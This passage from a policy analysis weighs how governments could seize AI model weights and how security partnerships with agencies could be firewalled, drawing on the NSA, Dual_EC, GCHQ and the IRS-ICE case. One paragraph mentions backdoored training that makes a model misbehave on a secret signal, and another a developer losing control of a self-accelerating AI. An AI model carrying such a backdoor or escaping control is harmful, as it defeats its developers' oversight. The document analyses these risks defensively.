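Existing law therefore gives the government more power to obtain service and information from a developer than to obtain the model weights. A president who wanted the weights quickly might order the company to hand them over anyway and let it sue.

### Truman and the steel mills

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a planned strike. Truman feared that a stoppage would leave American troops short of weapons. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure the next day to Congress, which neither approved nor reversed it.

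The companies sued. A district judge ruled for them on 29 April, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman gave the mills back, 55 days after taking them, and the workers went on strike.

In *Youngstown*, Truman's lawyers claimed that the Constitution itself gave the president the power to seize property. They had decided against using the seizure provisions of the Defense Production Act, which they called "much too cumbersome". Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that no statute authorised the seizure and that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, incorrectly describes the case as a limit on the Act.

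Justice Robert Jackson agreed and added a test that courts still use. It depends on what Congress has said.

1. If Congress has approved the president's action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events.
3. If the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

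Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on how the government could seize plants and Truman had not followed them.

An order to hand over weights could fall into any of these categories. If a court decided that Title I covers a copy of a model, the order would have Congress's approval. If not, the company would argue that Congress gave up on requisition when it let Title II expire, which would put the order in the third category. The government would reply that Congress had never considered model weights, and could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court upheld parts of the deal that freed American hostages in Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Without a statute, the order would probably fail unless the country was under attack.

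A new statute would remove most of the doubt, leaving the company to argue mainly about compensation and free speech. Congress can also act quickly when it is frightened, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act, a long law on surveillance and terrorism, within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. This supports jhallard's view that the wording of today's laws offers developers little lasting protection, but a majority of Congress would still have to vote for a new statute, which is one of the main obstacles to taking control.

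### Who wants to nationalise AI developers?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the word "nationalization" can confuse as much as it clarifies. A government can own half of a company without interfering in its management, or decide who may use a company's products without owning any of it.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies, arguing that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that this would take property without just compensation. The government can also buy shares by agreement, as it did in August 2025 when it acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel. But Lawfare reported that the Pentagon had not given senators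 a clear legal basis for its equity stakes, and that the Defense Production Act does not mention such stakes.

Other researchers start from a national AI project and ask how developers would join it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the legal route as an open question. It lists help with security as one way to bring developers in, alongside money, computing power and legal requirements. Security help would then be an incentive to join a government project, which is close to what critics fear, although a company could still decline.

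Wasil and colleagues describe an emergency in which an AI system begins to speed up AI research so much that its developer may lose control of it. They want the government to halt the project and secure the weights within 48 hours, and they expect the United States would then probably nationalise AI development. They do not say which law would authorise the halt, and no existing power clearly does. To act within two days, the government would therefore need either the company's agreement or a president willing to act first and defend the decision in court later.

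### From a legal order to a working system

Even a lawful order would not by itself give officials a model they could use. When the government seized the steel mills in 1952, the company presidents stayed at their posts and the steelworkers, whose union had welcomed the seizure, kept working. AI researchers might quit, and although the government can punish a company for disobeying, it can't force engineers to keep their jobs. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Officials who seized a developer could run its existing models without most of its staff, but would struggle to train better ones. If AI came to do most of the research, as Wasil and colleagues imagine, the staff would have much less power to resist.

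Good security also makes seizure harder. If a company keeps its weights in sealed hardware and divides the keys among several employees, police who enter the data centre won't be able to open the machines. A judge could order the employees to help, but that takes time and lets the company argue its case. But an agency that had helped design the system might already know how to get in, or have its own people among those who approve access.

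Publicity is another obstacle, though the government can sometimes avoid it. In 2007 officials secretly ordered Yahoo to hand over users' communications, and Yahoo lost its challenge in the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance. The public learned only in 2014 that the government had threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day. But that order rested on a surveillance statute that Congress had just passed, and no similar statute covers model weights. The order was also known to Yahoo's lawyers and reviewed by a judge, while an administrator with the right login could copy a model without telling the company's lawyers or a court.

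A security partnership that puts officials inside the company can remove most of the practical obstacles to taking control, because those officials already have access, cleared colleagues who will cooperate, and legal grounds for keeping their work secret. A partnership that consists of warnings and occasional tests removes few of these obstacles. A procurement contract can also remove some of them. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), new federal standards for buying AI require suppliers to give the government irrevocable rights of use, so officials would not need emergency powers to keep using what they had bought.

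The argument that a government could take control anyway is convincing when a president and Congress act openly together. They could take over a developer whether or not it had accepted government help, and refusing help might delay them by a few weeks. The argument is much less convincing for a small group of officials who want to use a model for something that Congress, the courts or the public would oppose. Without people inside the company, these officials would have to issue an order, reveal it to the company's lawyers and rely on engineers who might refuse. Critics mainly fear such officials, and a partnership that gave them logins, keys or a permanent presence in the company would help them considerably.

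A theft would also strengthen the government's legal position against a developer that had refused its help. The president would have the foreign threat that the 1977 Act requires, and Congress would have a reason to pass a stronger law.

### Copies abroad and at several companies

Storing weights in another country would not keep them from American officials. A court can order a company's American executives to produce a file they control, wherever it is, and the company would normally have a copy at home. But American police could not enter a data centre in London or Abu Dhabi without local permission, so it would be harder for American officials to gain sole possession of the model. The host government might also demand a copy under its own laws. American officials could prevent companies from storing weights abroad by restricting exports in advance. In January 2025 the Biden administration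 issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

Having several leading developers makes a government monopoly even harder. If officials seized one company, its competitors could keep running comparable models. Officials could send orders to all the companies at once, but each could sue, and judges might disagree with one another, as they did over Anthropic. This protection would be much weaker if the same agency guarded every company, because its staff could reach all the leading models without winning a lawsuit.

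## Can security help be kept apart from government use of the systems?

Supporters of partnership who accept that the bodies protecting a system could misuse their access need a firewall, a legal or organisational barrier that stops those bodies from using the system or passing on what they learn.

At an AI developer, such a barrier would have to prevent four kinds of misuse. The agency's staff could use the model themselves, for example to search a political opponent's network for flaws. They could copy the weights. They could share what they had seen, such as a training method, with colleagues who work as spies. And officials could use the company's need for protection to win concessions on other matters.

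A company that hosts the model can log the agency staff's queries and close their accounts, but it has to make copying the model physically difficult. Conversations between colleagues leave no trace on the company's machines, so it has to rely on rules and on the agency keeping the two groups of staff apart. Leverage over the company may leave no trace either, and the best defence against it is another source of security help.

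### The NSA's two sides

Until 2016 the NSA had separate directorates for spying on foreign communications and for protecting American ones. The agency's director enforced this internal separation and could change it.

After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many of the agency's documents in 2013, President Obama appointed five experts to review US surveillance. This panel, the President's Review Group, recommended turning the NSA's protective directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department. It argued that spies who have found a flaw in a system may not want anyone to fix it, and that managers notice a successful spying operation more readily than steady defensive work. Other experts had also told the group that they did not trust the NSA to put defence first.

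The group thought this conflict had worsened because civilians, soldiers and foreign targets now use the same products. The armed forces can secretly order their own staff to fix a flaw, but a fix for millions of civilian users also alerts the foreign targets. The NSA would face this conflict if it found a flaw in software that both an AI developer and a foreign ministry use.

The NSA (2016) did the opposite of what the group advised and announced a merger of the two directorates, as Volz (2016) reported in *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations*. The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, had complained of "walls of granite" between them, according to Fortune (2016). Fortune also reported that Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought the line between spying and defence in computer networks was "virtually nonexistent".

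The technical case for the merger was good, because people who break into networks know how others will try to do it. The review group accepted this but thought the two sides could share their knowledge while working in separate agencies. Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director, saw benefits in the merger but wanted to keep "the distinctions in law and authority", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*.

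In 2019 the NSA partly reversed the merger by setting up a new cybersecurity directorate. Neither change required a new law. There is no public evidence that the merger led the NSA to misuse what companies told it, but a company can't rely much on a separation that one official can end.

### A standard with a back door

The experience of NIST, the civilian standards agency, suggests that a separate agency also needs its own experts. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC, an NSA-designed method of generating random numbers. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

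Dual_EC's back door relies on its two fixed points, P and Q, which lie on an elliptic curve. Points on this type of curve can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers.

1. The generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, apart from 16 bits.
2. It multiplies P by s and uses the horizontal coordinate of that point as its next secret number.
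3. Whoever chose the points may know a number d for which P = dQ. Nobody else could feasibly work out d.
4. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore everything the generator will produce afterwards.

In 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that such a number might exist. Snowden's documents later indicated that the NSA had built in the weakness deliberately. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC in autumn 2013 (Kelsey, 2015) and removed it from the standard in April 2014 (Route Fifty, 2014).

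Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists* reports that outside experts concluded NIST had followed the NSA's wishes uncritically. A 2002 law requires NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST's advisers concluded that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice "and reject it when warranted". NIST (2014) published that conclusion and accepted that it needed more cryptographers of its own.

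The back door may also have helped a foreign state. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used Dual_EC with its own value of Q. In 2015 it disclosed that someone had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q, probably to read customers' encrypted traffic. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper's investigators had linked the change to Chinese hackers. A developer that accepts a secretly weakened standard from the government protecting it may therefore become easier for foreign spies to steal from.

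### Advising Google and tapping its cables

The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the NSA would help Google after the Chinese hack, and *Grab your tinfoil hats! Google teams up with the NSA* (Weintraub, 2010) repeated the report. Neither Google nor the NSA confirmed it. The privacy group EPIC asked the NSA for its correspondence with Google about the attack, but in 2012 an appeals court allowed the agency to refuse to say whether any existed.

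In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were secretly copying data from the cables linking Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The project was called MUSCULAR (Los Angeles Times, *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo*, 2013). The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, disputed that the agency had broken into the links (PBS NewsHour, *Snowden documents reveal that the NSA tapped Google and Yahoo data centers*, 2013).

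There is no public evidence that the NSA's advisers told its spies anything about Google's network. The spies needed only access to the cables between Google's buildings, where Google had left its traffic unencrypted. A perfect barrier between the advisers and the spies would have made no difference, because it would have restricted only the advisers.

Encryption was a better remedy, and Google could adopt it without a court order or the NSA's consent. According to The Tico Times (2013), the company was already rushing to encrypt the links before the story appeared, and its security chief, Eric Grosse, had called the effort "an arms race".

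### Inside the spy agency or outside it

Britain opened the NCSC, its cyber security centre, in 2016 as part of GCHQ. William Hague, a former foreign secretary, wrote in the foreword to Hannigan (2019) that the most important decisions in creating the centre were to put it inside GCHQ and to make part of its work public. Robert Hannigan ran GCHQ when the centre opened.

The main barrier between the NCSC and GCHQ's spies is the process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. Officials start by assuming they should tell the manufacturer about a flaw, but a technical panel, a board and then an oversight committee can decide otherwise. The NCSC usually supplies the board's chair, and its chief executive chairs the committee, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. The people in charge of defence therefore have a strong say in which flaws the spies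 may keep secret.

IPCO, the office that supervises Britain's surveillance powers, also carries out independent checks of this process. It began the checks at GCHQ's invitation and has been required by law to do them since December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. In 2019 IPCO found that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned whether it was assessing their combined risk over time. SecurityWeek pointed out that GCHQ had no duty to report publicly and that flaws received from the NSA were exempt.

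Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reported an argument by Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, that a centre separate from GCHQ would see fewer of the flaws that spies find and have less influence over what happened to them. This is a strong argument for placing defenders inside the spy agency. But an AI developer would also worry about what NCSC staff might learn about its models and methods, which the process for handling flaws doesn't cover.

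Germany keeps its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) outside its foreign intelligence service. The BSI grew out of that service's cipher office in 1991 but answers to the interior ministry. By law it may help police and intelligence agencies only against activities that threaten computer security or use computers, and it must record their requests. This still allows a wide range of help, because most serious crime now involves a computer.

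In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published documents showing that the BSI had worked on spyware for the federal police while publicly distancing itself from the project. Two years later the government set up a separate body to develop such tools, which made the BSI's defensive role clearer. The BSI's independence is still limited, because the interior ministry oversees it along with the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. In 2022 the minister removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a television programme alleged that he was too close to people with Russian ties. The ministry later found no grounds for disciplinary action.

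Neither country publishes enough to show which arrangement protects companies better. Germany's gives developers more reason to let officials in, but Britain's probably gives officials better knowledge of how states attack.

### Limits on what officials do with information

The 2015 information-sharing act restricts how agencies use the information that companies send them. They may use it for cybersecurity, to prevent death or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute crimes such as fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They generally may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities. The Defense Department and the intelligence director's office still receive much of the information, so the act limits their use of it more than their access to it. Inspectors general check compliance every two years. If the act lapses again, the limits will still cover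 information that companies shared before then.

A 2002 law created a stricter programme for protected infrastructure information, under which companies describe their weaknesses to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials can't release the information to the public or use it in a civil suit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for a year and must be fired. But officials can use the information in criminal investigations, and the law gives companies no right to sue over violations. Even with the criminal penalties, companies still had little trust in the programme several years later. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office counted only about 290 submissions and found that companies were unsure who would see their information.

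Proxy boards keep a firm's foreign owner away from its secret work. When a foreign company owns an American firm that does such work, the Pentagon may require the owner to hand its voting rights to American citizens who hold clearances and have no earlier ties to it. These proxies run the firm, while the owner collects the profits and decides only a few large matters, such as a sale. The firm logs the owner's visits and files a report every year. If the firm breaks the rules, the Pentagon can withdraw its permission to do secret work.

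Proxy boards have a respectable record, although the Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that the Pentagon could not be sure its oversight was sufficient. The boards work largely because the government can ruin a firm that disobeys. At an AI developer, the board would have to restrain the government, which the company cannot threaten in a comparable way. A board could still supervise the agency's staff at the company, but somebody outside the executive branch would have to appoint it.

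### How the tax firewall gave way

Tax privacy rules are among the strongest firewalls in American law. Congress tightened them in 1976, after Watergate, and backed them with prison sentences for violators and a right to sue for damages. One exception lets another agency request information about a named taxpayer for officials "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation unrelated to tax.

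In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to use this exception to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Several IRS officials quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289, all to a single ICE employee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). Congress had not changed the law, but the administration had read a narrow exception as permission for a mass search.

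In February the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the exception covers addresses if the request is valid, so the agreement itself was probably lawful. In September the same court ruled that the IRS had probably broken the law in carrying it out. The IRS had given ICE taxpayers' addresses without requiring ICE to supply an address first, and it had not limited access to the data to people working on each case. The IRS had admitted that some of ICE's address entries read "Unknown Address".

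A judge in Washington first blocked further sharing on 21 November 2025, months after the IRS had given ICE the addresses. On 5 February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the data it already had (Talwani (2026), in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*). Thomson Reuters reported that the judge found ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal cases apart from its civil deportation work. The government appealed, and in October the appeals judges suggested that its reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

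An AI developer would be in a worse position than these taxpayers because a court could not easily trace copies of its model. Officials could also classify an arrangement with a developer, whereas the plaintiffs knew about the tax agreement.

One part of the court's remedy would suit AI well. The IRS must now tell the judge before it shares more data, and it can give that notice in secret. The D.C. Circuit approved this because unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

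### Six design options

The table applies these lessons to AI developers. A company could combine several of the options.

| Option | Route to control it closes | Security it gives up | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian protecting agency | Spies who learn early what a model can do | Some knowledge of how states attack | The president, through orders and appointments |
| Tests on replicas without real weights | Testers who use or copy the model | Flaws that exist only in the real system | Officials who press the company to allow live tests |
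| Help limited to standards and hardware checks | Guards and administrators with access to the site | Live monitoring and help during an attack | The agency, by secretly weakening a standard |
| Logged access that the company can end | Secret use of the model, and unlimited access | Speed, and some secrecy about the agency's methods | An administrator who alters the logs, or a government order |
| Penalties for misuse | Staff who use or pass on what they learn | Little, though cautious staff may share less | Prosecutors who bring no charges, or a president who pardons |
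| Reports to Congress and courts | Abuses that classification hides | More people know the company's weak points | Officials who withhold reports, or a Congress that ignores them |

A civilian agency needs enough experts to be able to disagree with the NSA. NIST had too few when it approved the Dual_EC random number generator. The agency also needs a legal duty not to share what it learns from companies with intelligence agencies. Congress could require both by law, but the president would still choose the agency's leaders.

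For a replica test, the company would set up a smaller copy of its system with the same hardware, software and procedures, and load it with a file of random numbers as large as the real weights. If testers got the file out, the company would know that a spy could have stolen the model. Random numbers are an adequate substitute because the difficulty of theft depends on the size of the file and the barriers around it. But a replica would probably not contain mistakes that staff had forgotten, such as the old test account through which Russian hackers entered Microsoft. The testers would also learn how the company's defences work, so this option would have to be combined with penalties.

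Standards can help a developer without giving anyone a login to its systems. Dual_EC shows that the developer must be able to check those standards. The developer can insist on constants that nobody could have chosen for a hidden purpose, and use devices from different makers together.

The British centre that examined Huawei's equipment is a precedent for hardware checks. Huawei paid for the centre, and the NCSC oversaw its work. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) insisted that the NCSC be free to choose which products to examine, after a contractual matter had limited its choice that year. An agency that checks a developer's chips would need the same freedom to choose samples, but not access to the machines that hold the weights.

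For logged access, the company could issue logins that expire every day unless it renews them. Officials who wanted to keep access against the company's wishes would then have to issue an order that the company's lawyers could see. A third party should hold the log so that neither side can alter it alone. After the leaks by Snowden, who had worked as a system administrator, the President's Review Group proposed special clearances that would let technical staff run a system without reading the secrets on it. At an AI developer, staff with such clearances could maintain machines on which the weights stayed encrypted.

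Penalties work best if somebody outside the executive branch can enforce them. A law for AI could let the company sue for a fixed sum, since it would struggle to prove how much a secret query had harmed it. A pardon would not cancel those damages. Personal liability might also make staff refuse an improper order even when the president approved of it.

Reports to Congress and the courts would have to cover the existence of each arrangement, because EPIC could not establish even whether Google and the NSA had one. A statute could require the agency to notify a judge before it gained any new form of access, as the IRS now must before it shares data. It could also guarantee the company's right to speak to its lawyers and to the congressional intelligence committees. The review group wanted gag orders on companies to lapse after 180 days unless a judge renewed them, and the same limit could apply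 here. Very few of the group's 46 recommendations had taken full effect two years later, according to EPIC's *Presidential Review Scorecard*, so a future administration might not adopt these rules voluntarily.

None of the six options by itself prevents an agency from using its help as leverage. An agency could obey every limit on access and still let a company know that it would get warnings faster if it were more helpful. Congress could reduce this pressure by requiring officials to share serious warnings and to put their reasons in writing whenever they withhold one. It could also let an inspector general check whether the agency treated companies that had quarrelled with the government differently from others.

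### Can guards protect what they cannot see?

Many security professionals would object that these limits defeat the purpose, because intruders hide wherever defenders can't look, and a team that has to ask for each log will always be behind. Levy made a similar argument about flaws, and Rogers made one about the NSA's two sides.

The objection is weaker for weights than for most other secrets. To catch someone copying a two-terabyte file, a monitor has to track how much data is leaving, where it is going, who has logged in and whether anyone has changed the software, but it doesn't need access to the model's answers or the weights themselves. Encrypting the weights also helps, because an intruder who takes over the monitor then gets nothing usable.

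The case for giving the agency access to the company's systems is stronger for other threats. A foreign agent might tamper with training so that a model misbehaves when it receives a secret signal, and finding this would require examining the model, not just watching the network. An intruder who used the model through a stolen account would also look normal until somebody read the questions they asked it. In both cases the company's own staff could check, using methods the agency had taught them, but they might be slower or miss something. During a live intrusion, the company could give the agency wider access for, say, 72 hours, with a judge's approval required for anything longer.

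Those who want spies and defenders to work together mainly want the defenders to learn from the spies. A firewall between the two can let spies tell defenders how foreign services break in, while barring defenders from telling spies what they saw at a company. Staff who had worked at a developer would also need a waiting period before moving to the spying side. But an intelligence agency that gets nothing in return has less reason to share its best knowledge, particularly when it might lose a source by giving a warning.

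## Which arrangement would leave the least danger: private, public or shared?

Firewalls can reduce but not eliminate the risk that officials misuse a system they protect. Keeping officials out has its own risks, because a foreign state may steal the system or the company's leaders may misuse it. The main proposals differ in which of these risks they leave in place.

The table gives rough judgements on four arrangements. "Capture" means that a few people gain control of a very capable AI system and use it for their own ends.

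| Arrangement | Theft | Capture by officials | Capture by company leaders | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers with outside advice | Likeliest, because spending on security means falling behind | Least likely, apart from emergency powers | Likeliest, with few outside checks | Fast |
| Private developers with mandatory security | Less likely, if inspectors are competent | Possible through threats to a company's licence | Somewhat less likely | A little slower |
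| Joint or allied venture | Less likely, though more partners mean more people to recruit | Depends on who holds the weights | Less likely | Slow to set up |
| Single government-led project | Hardest to carry out, but most tempting | Likeliest, with no competitor left | Least likely | Disputed |

### Private developers, with and without mandatory security

Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* argues that a technology this dangerous can't stay in the hands of "oligarchs". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* objects that every revolution in communications technology has brought similar calls for political control. Much of the dispute is about whether executives or officials are more dangerous.

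Aschenbrenner mainly fears company executives. He warned in Situational Awareness that the head of a private company with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might be able to overthrow the US government.

Private developers also have weak incentives to invest in security. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes a former OpenAI researcher's guess that the company's leaders understood the problem but expected only a mild penalty for bad security. Slowing down to fix it could have made them lose the race.

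Mandatory security would help because every competitor would bear the cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks companies are unlikely to adopt security levels SL4 or SL5 unless the government both requires and helps all of them to do so. Some staff restrictions, such as excluding foreign citizens, could be illegal discrimination if a company imposed them on its own. Belfield would let governments enforce the rules by denying violators the chips they need for large training runs.

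Inspectors could enforce such rules without holding any weights. But an official who can cut off a company's chips could use that powerful threat in a dispute unrelated to security. Written standards, private assessors and a right to go to court would make this harder.

Aschenbrenner expects regulation to be too slow once AI starts to improve itself. He imagines managers who are deciding whether to delay a training run by three months for safety when they learn that China has stolen the weights. This is a good argument for having someone ready to make urgent decisions, but a weaker one against security rules, because a government can write those years before the emergency.

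Some security rules would also restrain company leaders. Gladstone AI suggests that nobody on a project should be able to query a highly persuasive AI system alone. Applying this rule to a company's chief executive would help protect against a coup as well as spying.

### Joint and allied ventures

Aschenbrenner predicted a government project, which he called "The Project", that would be closer to a joint venture than to nationalisation. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with cloud companies and the government, much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wanted Congress involved and suggested Senate confirmation for key officials, because even the vice-president had not known about the Manhattan Project.

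Gladstone AI proposes a narrower role for the government. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists it interviewed, including some officials, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. Companies would therefore do the research. A department, probably Energy, would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Investors would share the profits from models that were safe to sell, while the government paid for security and oversight.

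This division of work would probably preserve much of the companies' speed. But it offers less protection against officials than it seems to, because someone planning to capture the system would most want to influence security and the chain of command. Gladstone AI prefers private background checks to government clearances, which it considers too slow. This would at least prevent officials from removing a researcher by revoking a clearance, though the vetting would be weaker.

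Belfield wants to bring in allied governments as well, and compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities.

| Quality (1 is best) | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to worsen a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If all criteria count equally, the allied project does best, with ranks that add up to 10, against 16 for each of the other two arrangements. But the ranks are one researcher's judgements and don't show how large the gaps are. The allied project's last place on feasibility may also outweigh everything else, because it can't protect anyone if governments never agree to set it up.

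In Belfield's plan, the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a trial, and decide every year or two whether to build a larger cluster. If the venture went well, chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to it, and private developers would join. The plan could therefore end with a single project, even though the venture would start alongside several competitors.

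The United States would probably make the decisions, while allies could object or leave. Belfield thinks this would discourage reckless or abusive decisions, because the Americans would need to keep their partners broadly satisfied. Allies have some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips.

But that leverage would work slowly. Belfield would put the data centres in the United States and have American agencies run their security. A partner that left could withhold money and future chips, which might delay the next model, but the current weights would stay in the United States. Allies would also have less reason to object if a president used the system only against domestic opponents.

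Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, ended badly for Britain, the junior partner. Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against others without each other's consent. After Roosevelt's death, Congress passed a law in 1946 that stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets, so Britain had to build its own bomb. The partnership also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union, though several Americans spied for the Soviets too.

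### A single government-led project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed safety plan for a centralised project, including several ways to stop dangerous work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create such a project.

1. Any technical employee who suspects an imminent danger can halt a training run, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
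2. The president can order an immediate halt.
3. A civilian board of technical experts must approve each major stage, such as starting to train a model or using it inside the project, by a supermajority. Congress would make its decisions binding.
4. Separate teams audit the project's safety work and estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
5. Planners prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

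These measures could catch an unsafe model, but they would do much less to stop an official from misusing a safe one. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategic uses to others, so a president who wanted to use a reliable model against political opponents might not need its approval. She treats the wider problem of concentrated power as outside her paper's scope.

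Forethought makes a related objection to any single project. The project's designers could add checks and balances or let many companies sell versions of its models, but leaders can reverse these policies. Competing companies, by contrast, have to offer good products to survive. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it considers this very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be faster. It could pool the country's chips, but it would probably add bureaucracy and lose some of the new ideas that competition produces. Governments can be slow to start. Aschenbrenner writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in early funding for atomic research, and that an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941.

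Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is especially relevant to theft. Fuchs could pass on a bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to build the bomb, while someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

### Would a state project provoke sabotage?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would try to stop a national project from succeeding.

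1. If superintelligence would give one state lasting dominance, its rivals will see the project as a threat to their survival.
2. They will know about it, because huge data centres are easy to see and spies can report on the research.
3. They can disrupt it more cheaply than they can match it, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, attacking power plants or data centres.
4. A state that expects such attacks has reason not to race for dominance.

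They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that the standoff also needs measures to keep it stable.

Gladstone AI agrees that nobody could hide such a project, but thinks sabotage is just as likely if private companies do the work. This is persuasive if rivals react only to what a system can do, but who owns the system may also affect how they interpret it. A company that sells its model around the world gives other countries some reason to expect access, while a project run by security agencies looks more like a weapon. Gladstone AI's plan would strengthen that impression because it includes offensive operations against foreign AI projects from the first day.

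Belfield expects an allied project to frighten rivals less, because an American president would find it hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack. But if the president makes the decisions and American agencies guard the machines, a rival might doubt that the president would consult the allies before attacking.

Strong security can make this kind of deterrence harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the threat of sabotage works only if projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival states to observe and disrupt. SL5 is meant to stop those states, and a rival that could no longer see inside an American project might assume the worst and attack its power supply. Inspections that revealed the scale and purpose of a training run, but not the weights, might reduce that fear, though both governments would have to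 trust the inspection method.

Sabotage can also lead to theft. Gladstone AI describes attacks costing about $20,000 that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months. If an enemy destroyed the most secure data centre, the developer would have to stop work or move it to a less secure one, where it would be easier to steal. A single project with one protected site would be especially vulnerable.

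### A break-even rule

A security partnership is worth accepting if:

(fall in the probability of theft × loss from theft) > (rise in the probability of capture × loss from capture)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that partnership cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent and raises the chance of capture from 2 to 7 per cent. Theft becomes 40 percentage points less likely and capture 5 points more likely, so partnership leaves less danger unless capture would be at least 8 times (40 ÷ 5) as bad as theft.

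Emergency powers could change the answer. If they put the chance of capture at 5 per cent without partnership, and partnership brings it to 7 per cent, the rise is only 2 points and the threshold becomes 40 ÷ 2 = 20. This assumes that partnership and emergency powers are largely two routes to the same seizure. If partnership instead added 5 points of its own, bringing the total to 10 per cent, the threshold would stay at 8.

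Supporters and critics of partnership disagree about every number in the rule.

| Input | Supporters tend to think | Critics tend to think |
|---|---|---|
| Theft without partnership | Close to certain once a strong state makes it a priority | Less likely if companies fix their ordinary weaknesses |
| Fall in theft | Large, because agencies know how spies work | Smaller, because agencies have lost their own secrets |
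| Capture without partnership | Already possible, by executives or through emergency powers | Unlikely while several companies compete |
| Rise in capture | Small, because laws and officials restrain a president | Large, because officials gain access, secrecy and a say over staff |
| Loss from theft | A decisive advantage for a dictatorship | A shorter lead, limited by the thief's supply of chips |
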